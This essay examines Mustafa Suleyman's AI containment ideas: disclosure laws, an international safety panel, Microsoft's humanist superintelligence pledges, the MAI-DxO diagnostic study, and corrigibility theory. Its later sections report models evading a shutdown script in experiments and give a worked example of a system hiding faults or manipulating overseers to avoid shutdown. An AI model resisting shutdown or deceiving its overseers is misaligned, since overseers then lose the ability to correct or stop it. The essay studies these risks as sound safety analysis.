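California and New York have passed milder laws, which mostly require disclosure and fall far short of licensing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2%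 of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

Still, disclosure helps lawmakers learn what they are regulating. Suleyman thought they didn't know, and that they couldn't regulate well until they did. Disclosure requirements have also spread from state to state. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois modeled its act on the California and New York laws. Pritzker complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar.

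The laws apply to large companies, which is where Suleyman said regulators should start. He told journalists at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 to "focus on the big guys," according to City AM's *Entrepreneur says ‘focus on the big guys’ at AI safety summit*. This is sensible while only big companies can build the most capable models. However, Suleyman's main fear in the book is that small groups will get hold of them, and a small group running a downloaded model would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold and would not have to publish a safety framework. If downloadable models are only months behind the most capable ones, the rules would cover a dangerous capability for only a few months before people outside the rules had it too.

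### Alliances and the scientific panel

Suleyman's most detailed proposals in 2023 were for international institutions. He and Bremmer wanted at least three. A scientific body would establish the facts about AI. An arrangement between the United States and China would prevent an arms race, using arms-control methods to monitor chips and data centers. A "Geotechnology Stability Board", modeled on the board that monitors the world's financial system, would respond when something went wrong. They thought all of this had to be nearly watertight, because AI safety depends on the least careful participant. Countries that cut their carbon emissions reduce the total even if one country refuses to, but if one country lets a dangerous AI model escape, the caution of the others may count for very little.

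He developed the idea of the scientific body further that October. Suleyman (2023), *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. It was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gathers and assesses climate science for governments. Computer scientists would run the panel, not diplomats or political appointees. It would report regularly on which models exist, what they can do, what risks they pose and where they might be in three years. It would do no research of its own and propose no policies, which Suleyman and Schmidt thought would keep it impartial and cheap. If companies refused access, it would collect whatever information was public.

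A week later the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, published a fuller version. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues' *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023) lists seven names, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Two of the seven, Suleyman and Amodei, were running companies whose models the panel would have assessed. This makes the panel's independence from the companies more important, but it is not a reason to reject the idea, since the companies have the information the panel would need.

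This proposal has come closer to happening than any of his others. Governments at the November 2023 summit backed an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Scientists from rival countries are also still talking to each other. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of an exchange that May with Chinese, Japanese and Singaporean participants, covers how to verify and control highly capable systems and how to respond to incidents.

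Agreeing on facts is easier than acting on them, though. The IPCC was founded in 1988, and global emissions are far higher now than they were then. A treaty that limits what anyone may build would be a much bigger step. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training until development can continue safely. Much of the proposal is about verification, because the parties would not trust each other.

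Here two of the ten steps conflict. A treaty like this needs China's cooperation, and the United States has been using its best choke point against China. Suleyman himself predicted the resentment when he called the chip controls economic war, and he noted that China had already responded with restrictions on raw materials. The controls may give Washington something to trade away in a negotiation, but until then they are a good example of the incoherence that the tenth step warns about.

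### A pause, later

Suleyman told Marketplace in *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023) that containment means people should always have "the ability to slow down" or even stop completely, but he did not want to stop at that time. He had agreed in an earlier interview that developers might eventually need to slow down, but he put both that need and the danger of systems running out of control about ten years off. He told 80,000 Hours that "ten years" was only his way of saying "medium term".

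He also said that autonomy and self-improvement, the two capabilities he had promised to step back from, might bring the date forward. These are more useful than a date because people can watch for them. But he did not say who would decide when the time had come or how they would make everyone else stop. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that Washington and Beijing would see a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament", and they gave no reason in their essay to think the two governments would see it differently in 2033. If a pause will eventually be necessary, the agreement and the means of checking it have to exist beforehand. Herrera reported that by September 2026 Suleyman was calling on the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety.

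### Is buying time containment?

A critic could object that slowing a technology down doesn't contain it. If nobody ever finds a defense against engineered pandemics, a ten-year delay would give people ten more valuable years but wouldn't prevent the pandemic. By this reasoning, the choke points and any pause only postpone the failure.

The objection is right about delay by itself, but delay can decide the outcome when a defense is on its way. If a dangerous technique will reach amateurs in five years and laboratories need eight to install reliable screening of DNA orders, a three-year delay prevents the disaster altogether. Suleyman and Bhaskar borrow from the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose plan against engineered pathogens combines delay with detection and defense. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, reasoned similarly in July 2026 when it proposed delaying superintelligence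 until 2040. It doubts that people can prevent superintelligence but thinks they can slow it enough for the world to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

For AI, however, it is unclear what being ready would mean, because a defense against this year's models may not work against the next ones. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue in the book that containment has no end state, and that people must walk the narrow path "forever from here on out". In Suleyman (2024), *Containment for AI*, he calls containment a "first critical step" and not a final answer, and says it should leave people able, at the limit, to say no. This is a reasonable use of the word, since work that never ends can still do more than buy time, as the Dutch have shown by maintaining their dikes against the sea.

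But an effort that never ends has to succeed every year. If, for illustration, containment had a 1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of at least one failure within a century would be 63%, and over a long enough period it would approach certainty. If people halved the yearly risk every decade, the total chance would stay below 20% however long they continued. So containment without an end state can work, but only if the defenses keep improving relative to the danger. Improving them is the best use of the time gained from choke points. Suleyman himself, however, forecasts the opposite, a path that keeps narrowing.

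## What does the humanist superintelligence program promise not to build?

Most of the book's ten steps depended on governments, but as the head of a laboratory, Suleyman could also set limits himself. He had reason to in November 2025, because Microsoft had been free for only a few weeks to pursue AGI or superintelligence on its own. Its contract with OpenAI had previously barred it from doing so, he told Bloomberg (2025). Microsoft announced limits on such systems that month.

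Suleyman's essay of November 6 moves quickly between what Microsoft will do, what it is trying to do and what he would like to happen, so it is hard to read as a list of promises. The table below separates the three. A firm promise commits Microsoft to doing or not doing something. An aim describes what the team is trying to build, and the team could fail without anyone breaking a promise. A hope depends partly on luck or on other people.

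| Commitment | Suleyman's words | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No unlimited superintelligence | "we are not building a superintelligence at any cost, with no limits" | Firm promise |
| Safety before speed | "proactively avoiding harm and then accelerating" | Firm promise |
| Explaining the work in public | "you can expect more from me and MAI" | Firm promise |
| Permanent subordination to people | "keeps humanity in the driving seat, always" | Aim, worded as a promise |
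| Restricted autonomy | "real restrictions on autonomy" | Aim |
| Specialization | "tend towards the domain specific" | Aim |
| Protecting human work | "support and grow human roles, not take them away" | Aim |
| Avoiding danger | "my hope is that this can avoid some of the risks" | Hope |
| Other developers doing the same | "an industry shift in approach" | Hope |

The program's firm promises are also its vaguest. Any developer that set even one weak limit could truthfully say it was not building a superintelligence "with no limits".

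"Avoiding harm and then accelerating" is better, and Suleyman stresses that "the order is key". He presumably means that safety takes priority when the two conflict, so Microsoft would accept a three-month delay to a release if a thorough safety test required it. He can't literally mean that one comes before the other in time, because he also thinks that people must keep containing a self-improving system forever, and the moment to accelerate would never come. Giving safety priority is a real commitment, but outsiders rarely see such decisions and would struggle to tell whether Microsoft was keeping it.

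Permanent subordination sounds like the program's firmest promise, but the team doesn't seem to know yet how to keep it. Suleyman describes an AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box", yet he also writes that his team wants to "explore" how the most advanced AI can keep humanity in control. On the team's own page, Suleyman (2025), in *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, uses the phrase "designed to remain controllable", which is more accurate because a design can fail.

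Suleyman rejects "high degrees of autonomy" without saying how much is high. A Copilot feature he described to Bloomberg suggests what a restriction might look like. It shops for the user by typing into a browser and clicking buttons, and it asks permission before each new action, which he said made it "quite safe". The limit is clear, but an agent that needs 500 steps for an afternoon's work would interrupt its user 500 times, and most users would soon look for a way to turn the requests off. Microsoft's customers will press it to loosen this restriction.

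Suleyman doesn't seem to believe in the program's aim for human work. A month after the essay, he told Bloomberg it was "inevitable" that machines would become more capable than people at most work within 20 or 30 years, perhaps much sooner. He wanted governments to fund people through "a massive transition". That policy may well be right, but governments would not need it if AI only supported human roles.

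### Two admissions

Suleyman admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about control, and he invites readers to prove him wrong ("Perhaps I'm missing something"). Until somebody finds an answer, he wants people to study routes "both towards and away from superintelligence", as well as alternative forms of it. Humanist superintelligence is the alternative he proposes.

Surprisingly, then, he expects this alternative always to serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". If alignment research fails, and nobody learns how to make a very capable system care about people, the only things in the essay that could keep the system serving human interests are the limits on its domain and autonomy. Relying on these limits alone assumes that people can control a system they haven't aligned.

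Suleyman also admits that less careful developers may move faster, which he calls "a collective action problem". If a careful laboratory needs three years to build its system and a careless one needs two, the careful laboratory could keep every promise in the table and still finish a year after the careless one has built an uncontrolled superintelligence. Suleyman's answer is "meaningful coordination across companies and governments", but he does not say how to bring it about.

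He also says that Microsoft AI rejects "narratives about a race to AGI". The same day, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) covered his announcement as an entry into such a race. The headline seems fair, because Microsoft has rivals working toward a similar goal. Bloomberg also noted one industry watcher's suggestion that his approach may clash with Microsoft's need to justify its investment in AI.

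The promises cover only what Microsoft itself builds. Suleyman told Bloomberg that under the revised deal, Microsoft keeps a license to everything OpenAI builds until 2032. If OpenAI made a superintelligence with few limits, Microsoft could sell it to customers without breaking the promises.

### The "anti-goal" and the pledge to stop

Later in November 2025, Suleyman called superintelligence without limits an "anti-goal", something to avoid. He described it more fully to Bloomberg in December, saying that the industry uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that can learn any new task and outperform "all humans combined, at all tasks". He said he preferred humanist superintelligence.

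But later in the same interview, he said that the revised OpenAI deal allowed his team to work on techniques with "the potential to exceed human performance at all tasks". That sounds a lot like the anti-goal, since in the essay he had contrasted his program with AI "designed to beat all humans at all tasks".

Suleyman could reply that a general technique can produce a specialized system, or that a system may surpass people at everything and still be safe if it has few permissions. The second reply gives up specialization as a protection and leaves only restricted autonomy.

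In the same interview, Suleyman pledged that if a system could "run away from us", Microsoft won't continue with it "until we can prove that it will remain safe". TelecomTalk reported this as a warning that the company would "abandon" any such system, but the pledge is to suspend work until safety is proven. This is still a demanding rule, because it places the burden of proof on the developer.

A moment later Suleyman agreed to a weaker standard. The interviewer asked whether he would hold back the *release* of a superintelligence until he was confident that people could control it. "Yeah, I think that's right," he said, and called containment and alignment "red lines". Confidence is much easier to reach than proof, and release comes after most of the development. A system that could escape control might do so inside the laboratory, before any customer had used it, so it matters a great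 deal which of the two standards Microsoft intends to follow.

Suleyman named setting goals, improving one's own code and acting autonomously as three capabilities that raise the risk. In December 2025 he saw no sign of AI systems improving themselves or operating autonomously, but he expected these capabilities to start emerging within five or perhaps ten years. When they do, he wants more caution, audits and government involvement, and "proactive declarations about how close we are". These are sensible precautions, but none of them commits a laboratory to stopping, and a laboratory could regularly declare that it was getting closer while continuing its work.

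In the interview, Suleyman says "we" would decide whether to halt development. The essay leaves open who should assess the risk of losing control and "who gets to judge" whether developers are putting humanity first. If the decision falls to Suleyman, he will have to judge whether to halt his own overriding mission.

Suleyman gives no test or threshold for the pledge in either the essay or the interview. The draft code of conduct, which is far more detailed about how Microsoft's models should behave, came out nine months after the interview. A usable rule would have to be something like this: if a model gets out of its test environment more than once in a thousand attempts, training stops, and only a committee that does not report to the head of the project can restart it. The number is invented, and a good committee might choose a very different one. But outsiders could tell whether Microsoft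 had followed such a rule, which they can't do with the current pledge.

A rule is useless if nobody notices when it is broken. Bloomberg's interviewer raised the case of Microsoft disabling some services used by Israel's Ministry of Defense after the *Guardian* reported that they might be enabling mass surveillance. Microsoft had earlier said it had no evidence that its products had harmed people or that the Israeli government had broken its terms. Suleyman praised the reporting and conceded that it is hard to have confidence in controls over such complicated systems. This was misuse by a customer, which is a different problem from an AI escaping control. But Microsoft made the change because of journalists, who are unlikely to be watching when an AI is trained.

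### A medical superintelligence

Suleyman's main example of a limited system is MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator). *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced it in June 2025 as a step toward medical superintelligence. It shows fairly well what limiting a system's domain can and can't do.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around her tonsils. The player, a doctor or an AI, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never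 did, the model invents a plausible result, because a missing result would hint that the player is on the wrong track. Another model then grades the diagnosis against the published answer.

MAI-DxO has one language model play the parts of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks for mistakes. They debate before each step. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had secretly drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer early on and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

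In its most accurate setting, which combines several panels, the system solved 85.5% of the cases. The 21 doctors who took part averaged 20%, and the best of them scored 41%, but Suleyman's essay treats the average as the doctors' maximum. He also writes that doctors need many more expensive tests, but the system's most accurate setting spent $7,184 per case, compared with the doctors' $2,963. A cheaper setting was more accurate than the doctors and spent less, solving 79.9% of the cases for about $2,400 each, so he could have cited that result without exaggerating.

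The doctors were also at a disadvantage. They were all generalists, and the researchers told them not to use search engines or any other outside source, since the answers are online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study took away textbooks and colleagues, which real doctors rely on, and that 21 doctors were too few to support broad conclusions. The AI was also given all 304 cases and the doctors only the 56 newest, but this probably didn't help the AI, which tended to do better on those 56.

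In October 2026 Microsoft's researchers published a study in *Science* that removed part of the handicap. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, has the fuller figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors without references | Doctors with textbooks and web search |
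|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 22% | 36% |

On records from American emergency departments, which are closer to typical cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

Looking things up raised the doctors' score on the hard cases by 14 points, which cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47. Carvalho and colleagues were right that the closed-book rule mattered, but it accounted for only a bit under a quarter of the original lead. The lead is smaller on emergency cases, at 33 points, mostly because the doctors do better there. The journal's editors choose cases that are difficult and instructive, so doctors look worse on them than they would on ordinary clinic cases.

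Both studies left out the people who would normally handle such cases. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that cases this hard usually go to specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI like theirs should compete with one physician or with a hospital team. Suleyman defined superintelligence to Bloomberg as AI that beats all humans combined, but nobody has shown that MAI-DxO can beat a hospital's cardiology department. The simulation also did not establish patient outcomes, as EconoTimes noted in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, which should be much more informative.

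The results are still impressive, but the finding in the 2025 study most relevant to what Microsoft promises not to build is that the o3 model solved 78.6% of the cases with only a short prompt and no panel of doctors. o3 is a general-purpose model that also writes software and essays. Adding the standard version of the panel raised its accuracy by about three points, which was not statistically significant, though it cut the cost of testing by about 40%. According to Сизов, much of the improvement in the 2026 results also came from stronger underlying models, and the best scores came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

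So the "medical superintelligence" is a general AI model with medical instructions. Unlike a chess program, MAI-DxO is narrow only because its makers restrict it to asking questions, ordering tests and naming a disease. Suleyman is right that it poses a less severe containment problem in that setting, and a hospital could reasonably feel safe using it. But whoever built the underlying general model had to deal with the harder containment problem. If that model were as capable as the systems he worries about, the medical instructions would protect people only as long as the model followed them.

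### A companion for everyone

Another of the essay's three examples, a cheap AI companion for everyone, hardly has a domain, since people bring their companions whatever is on their minds. Suleyman wants it to help people "learn, act, be productive and feel supported". It would tutor students, share the mental load of daily life and serve as a sounding board.

Suleyman described his own use of Copilot to Bloomberg. He keeps a table of favorite films in it and asks it for similar ones. On the drive home, he talks to it for ten minutes about whatever frustrated him that day, and it remembers most of what he tells it. He is proud that many people use it for companionship, therapy and difficult life decisions. Asked whether it was a friend, a therapist or a family member, he said it was "a little bit of everything".

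Suleyman lists the companion among the places where humanist superintelligence "will count", next to medicine and clean energy, so it is hard to defend the domain limit by saying that a companion is a harmless assistant that remembers your films and doesn't need to be superintelligent. He wrote only that his systems "tend towards" specialization, which leaves room for exceptions. But a companion for everyone would be an exception with several billion users, and Microsoft AI has since built general-purpose models of its own.

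The specialized systems may not stay separate, either. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes an advanced healthcare model that the company is creating with the Mayo Clinic. The company expects the model to improve Copilot Health, the assistant's medical service, which is a sensible use for it. If Microsoft did the same with superhuman legal and programming models, each model could stay within its domain while the companion that used them all had no such limit.

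A companion's safety would therefore have to come from restricted autonomy or subordination, the remaining candidates. Both are awkward for this product. People will want a companion that gets things done without asking permission at every step. Suleyman also wants it to be "not afraid to push back in your best interests". A good friend does this, but it requires the AI to form its own view of what is good for its user. Pushing back is harmless enough when the companion can only talk, but if it can also spend money and send messages, Microsoft will have to decide what it may do when its user disagrees.

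## Can an AI system be controlled before it is aligned?

Suleyman wants the limits on humanist superintelligence to hold even if research on alignment fails. In January 2026 he extended this advice to the whole industry, writing on X that "you can't steer something you can't control" and that containment has to come first, because alignment without it is "the equivalent of asking nicely". The news report *Microsoft AI CEO*, which quotes the post, explains that containment here means enforcing limits on a system and restricting its agency.

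The remark about steering is a good argument. Developers are unlikely to give a complicated system exactly the right goals on their first attempt, so they need to be able to stop it, find out what went wrong and try again. If the system can prevent them from stopping it, they may not get another attempt.

"Asking nicely" is a less fair description of alignment. If alignment succeeds, nobody has to ask, because the system's goals already match people's. The phrase does fit a system whose alignment nobody can check, which may be every very capable system for some time. Banks have a similar problem with cashiers, so they hire people who seem honest and also lock the vault, and it would be odd to argue about which comes first. Suleyman seems to agree that both containment and alignment are necessary, since late in 2026 he said "we should not build" a system that "we can't align". By "first" he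 probably means that containment should be in place before anyone relies on alignment.

### From containing a technology to containing a machine

In his book, Suleyman treated containment as a job for a whole society. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an extract from the book, describes it as "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms". He writes that containment is usually more like a set of guardrails, and warns against picturing "a kind of magic box" that seals a technology away, though rogue malware or a pathogen might call for something that drastic. By January 2026, he was recommending an approach much closer to sealing AI away.

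What Suleyman means by containment changed along with his worries. In 2023 he was mostly afraid of what people would do with AI. Controlling who gets a powerful AI makes sense if the danger is a terrorist using it, but if the AI may act by itself, the AI itself has to be controlled too.

The extract lists nine questions for judging how hard a technology will be to contain. The first two are whether it is general or specific and whether it can operate without oversight. A developer can largely decide these, and Suleyman chose to limit both in humanist superintelligence. The other seven are whether the technology is getting cheaper, is turning from physical things into software, needs scarce materials or skills, gives small groups great power, favors attack over defense, gives a country a strategic advantage, and has safe alternatives. Microsoft can do very little about the strategic value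 of AI to China.

So even if Microsoft contained its own systems perfectly, the world could remain nearly as exposed as before. Suppose that ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, and that their failures are independent. The chance that at least one loses control is about 40%. If Microsoft is one of the ten and cuts its risk to zero, the total falls only to about 37%. These figures are invented, but similar ones would lead to the same conclusion. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) describes a possible outcome in which some companies and governments control their own AIs but cannot protect their people from uncontrolled ones.

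Suleyman admits that a careful developer could also be too slow. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares limiting an AI's abilities to slowing research, which helps while people look for a better solution. A political scientist commenting on the guide complained that people who discuss controlling AI keep writing "we", although politics always includes a "them".

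Containing one system may still help to contain the technology. Suleyman mentions in the extract that countries could ban CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer alternatives existed. If limited AI systems turned out to be nearly as useful as unlimited ones, governments would give up much less by banning the unlimited kind. Microsoft could therefore make a ban easier to accept, even though it can't impose one. This is probably the best argument for the program, but it requires governments willing to act. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for getting into a position to restrain development when safety requires it. It accepts that restraint might cede ground to authoritarian regimes, but holds that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

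### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom drew nearly the same distinction as Suleyman in 2014. He divided the methods for controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. *Superintelligence 13* describes several methods of capability control, including these four:

- Boxing keeps the system's contact with the outside world to a minimum. It needs some contact to be useful, and small leaks are hard to close.
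- Incentives make cooperation worth its while, for example through rewards that people control.
- Stunting restricts its abilities or its information. It is hard to weaken a system enough to make it safe without also making it useless, and a strong system may infer a lot from very little.
- Tripwires are tests that the system doesn't know about. If it crosses some boundary, its developers shut it down.

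None of these is very reassuring alone. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system might not trust people to deliver a promised reward. It also cites an experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggesting that an AI which only answers questions could still manipulate the person asking. Another researcher has proposed letting it answer only yes or no, which would help but would make it less useful for work such as medicine.

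Suleyman's limits on domain and autonomy are mostly stunting and boxing, but he also wants AI to be "subordinate", which can depend on the system's goals. Bostrom counts teaching an AI to stay within constraints as motivation selection. Suleyman's own product, Copilot, has a shopping feature that asks permission before each action, which could count as containment or alignment. The feature is contained if the browser blocks every click until the user agrees, but if the model has merely learned to ask, its makers are relying on alignment and Suleyman's complaint about asking nicely applies.

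According to a discussion of Bostrom's book published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, Bostrom held that people must put either kind of method in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because they may be unable to constrain it afterwards. This supports Suleyman's view that containment must come early, but it equally supports working on alignment early.

### Would it let people turn it off?

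The most obvious form of containment is an off switch. Brian Clegg, who reviewed Bostrom's book and is quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to ways of switching an AI off, "if necessary by shutting down the power station".

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues agree that a simple system can easily be made to shut down at the press of a button. This becomes difficult when a system is general and autonomous enough to consider preventing the shutdown, for instance by persuading its programmers not to press the button. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction. It must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive them, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must ensure that any systems it creates are corrigible too.

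It is surprisingly hard to write down a goal that produces this behavior. The obvious approach is to reward the system for doing its task as long as nobody presses the button, and for shutting down once somebody does. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The system can lower that chance to 10% by hiding its faults, or raise it to 90% by misbehaving on purpose. Either takes effort that reduces the task's value by 1 point. The numbers are made up, but the structure of the example follows Soares and colleagues. The table shows the system's expected points.

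| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide faults | Misbehave on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the system gets no reward for being shut down, it does best by hiding its faults. If the reward is 20, it does best by behaving so badly that somebody turns it off. In this example, only a reward between 7.75 and 10.25 makes it leave the button alone, because it then gains almost nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown. But if the task turns out to be worth 20 points, the reward has to be between 17.75 and 20.25, and a system with the old reward goes back to hiding its faults.

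*Human Control* (2023) notes that even a perfectly balanced system, one that is indifferent to being shut down, may have no incentive to preserve a mechanism used only for shutdown, or to avoid building other systems that ignore the button. It found that no algorithm had yet met all the conditions that Soares and colleagues set. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls the research "something of an impasse" and proposes giving the system strict duties instead of a balance of rewards. But it admits that the system would look for loopholes, so developers would still face the alignment problem of specifying the duties precisely and training the system to follow them.

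Another approach is to build a system that tries to serve a person but is unsure what that person wants. Such a system accepts being turned off because the person turning it off probably knows something it doesn't. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this requires a system that already tries to serve people, and building one is a difficult unsolved problem. The approach therefore requires alignment first. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that a system that learns its goals from people may also have an incentive to manipulate them into removing its restrictions.

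*Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method for making a system corrigible, or willing to accept correction, that can be added to any goal, good or bad. The paper says the method meets four of the five conditions for a shutdown button, and that an extension addresses the fifth, which concerns the new systems a system creates. If the method works in practice, it would be close to what Suleyman needs, because developers could correct a system without first working out what goals it should have. Nayebi (2026) similarly describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than the whole of human values. But willingness to accept correction is itself a small part of alignment, and containment may be impossible without it.

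Soares and colleagues would object more directly to Suleyman's putting containment before alignment. They think it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system smarter than people might find a way around limits that looked solid. They write that the way to fix a toaster that burns bread is not to add a refrigerating element that fights the heating coil. They are right that a developer who knows that a system wants to resist should fix that first. But developers often won't know, so limits are still a sensible precaution, like a fuse in the toaster's plug.

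#### Is shutdown really so difficult?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks nobody has shown that shutting down an AI system would be difficult when it matters most, as the system is about to cause a catastrophe. The usual argument for difficulty is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running. Thorstad replies that a system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a global catastrophe would ruin many of them. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat the disgusting things he picks up on walks but prefers to drop them when asked. An AI could likewise prefer to continue its task, but prefer to stop when somebody asks.

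Thorstad examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 leading models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, kept answering questions between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and separately by giving a reason for the shutdown.

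Thorstad concludes that the experiment is not strong evidence that models resist when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. He adds that the problem lay largely with one model, Grok 4, and that nothing harmful was at stake, so the results give little reason to expect resistance in a catastrophe. This seems right about those models, but it is less comforting for Suleyman, because the researchers got the models to stop by wording the request better. That is some evidence that alignment was going fairly well, but almost no evidence about whether anyone could have stopped a model that understood the request and refused.

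Thorstad argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem make systems perform worse, so a company would need good evidence of the danger before adopting them. Suleyman's rule would require the company to adopt them before it had that evidence.

### The proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence

All of this would be a waste of time if containment were mathematically impossible, as Alfonseca and colleagues argue. They start from a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936: no single procedure can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Their proof goes roughly like this:

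1. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm checker. It takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Pick any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if and only if *T* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
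4. So the checker's verdict on the new program also reveals whether *T* stops.
5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so the checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. Therefore no perfect harm checker can exist.

To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Checking it would then mean checking every possible program.

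The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 and notes that it concerns arbitrary programs. Engineers only need to be right about the particular program they are about to run. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

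One of the paper's own examples has since been partly settled. In a draft of the article, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) discussed "busy beavers", very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. At the time, people believed that about 40 five-state programs would run forever but couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

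A checker can also be safe without being perfect if it is allowed to reject harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks its harmful actions and allows all the others. A company could drop the second requirement and run only programs that come with a proof of safety. It would reject many harmless programs, but no harmful ones would get through, assuming the proofs covered the right kinds of harm. Engineers already use formal proofs for some safety-critical software, such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues concede in their 2021 paper that approximate methods might, at best, bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero. Most people would accept an error rate of one in a trillion, but nobody knows how to achieve it.

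A bigger obstacle is that developers don't build today's leading models to be checkable. Training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read as an engineer reads code. CSER suggests that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. But one of the most useful things models do is write software and run it, which more or less means running arbitrary programs. CSER also grants that a program's consequences can be predictable in principle and still surprise everyone in practice. Suleyman's 2025 essay calls for "provable, robust containment". This isn't mathematically impossible for a particular system, but a laboratory that insisted on it now would probably have to give up most of what its customers pay for.

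### What narrow systems buy

A narrow system avoids some of this trouble. The makers of a diagnostic system like MAI-DxO don't have to worry about what it would do with a bank account. Misbehavior is also easier to spot, because a diagnostic system has no reason to send even one email, while an office assistant might send 40 in a morning as part of its job. If Soares and colleagues are right that resistance to shutdown requires both autonomy and general intelligence, withholding either should help prevent it.

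Requiring human approval also helps, as long as the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one. On Microsoft's very hard medical cases, the AI was right more than twice as often as doctors who could look things up. A doctor who often overruled it on such cases would probably do patients more harm than good, and would soon learn to approve its proposals routinely. The system would then have a great deal of autonomy without any change in its permissions.

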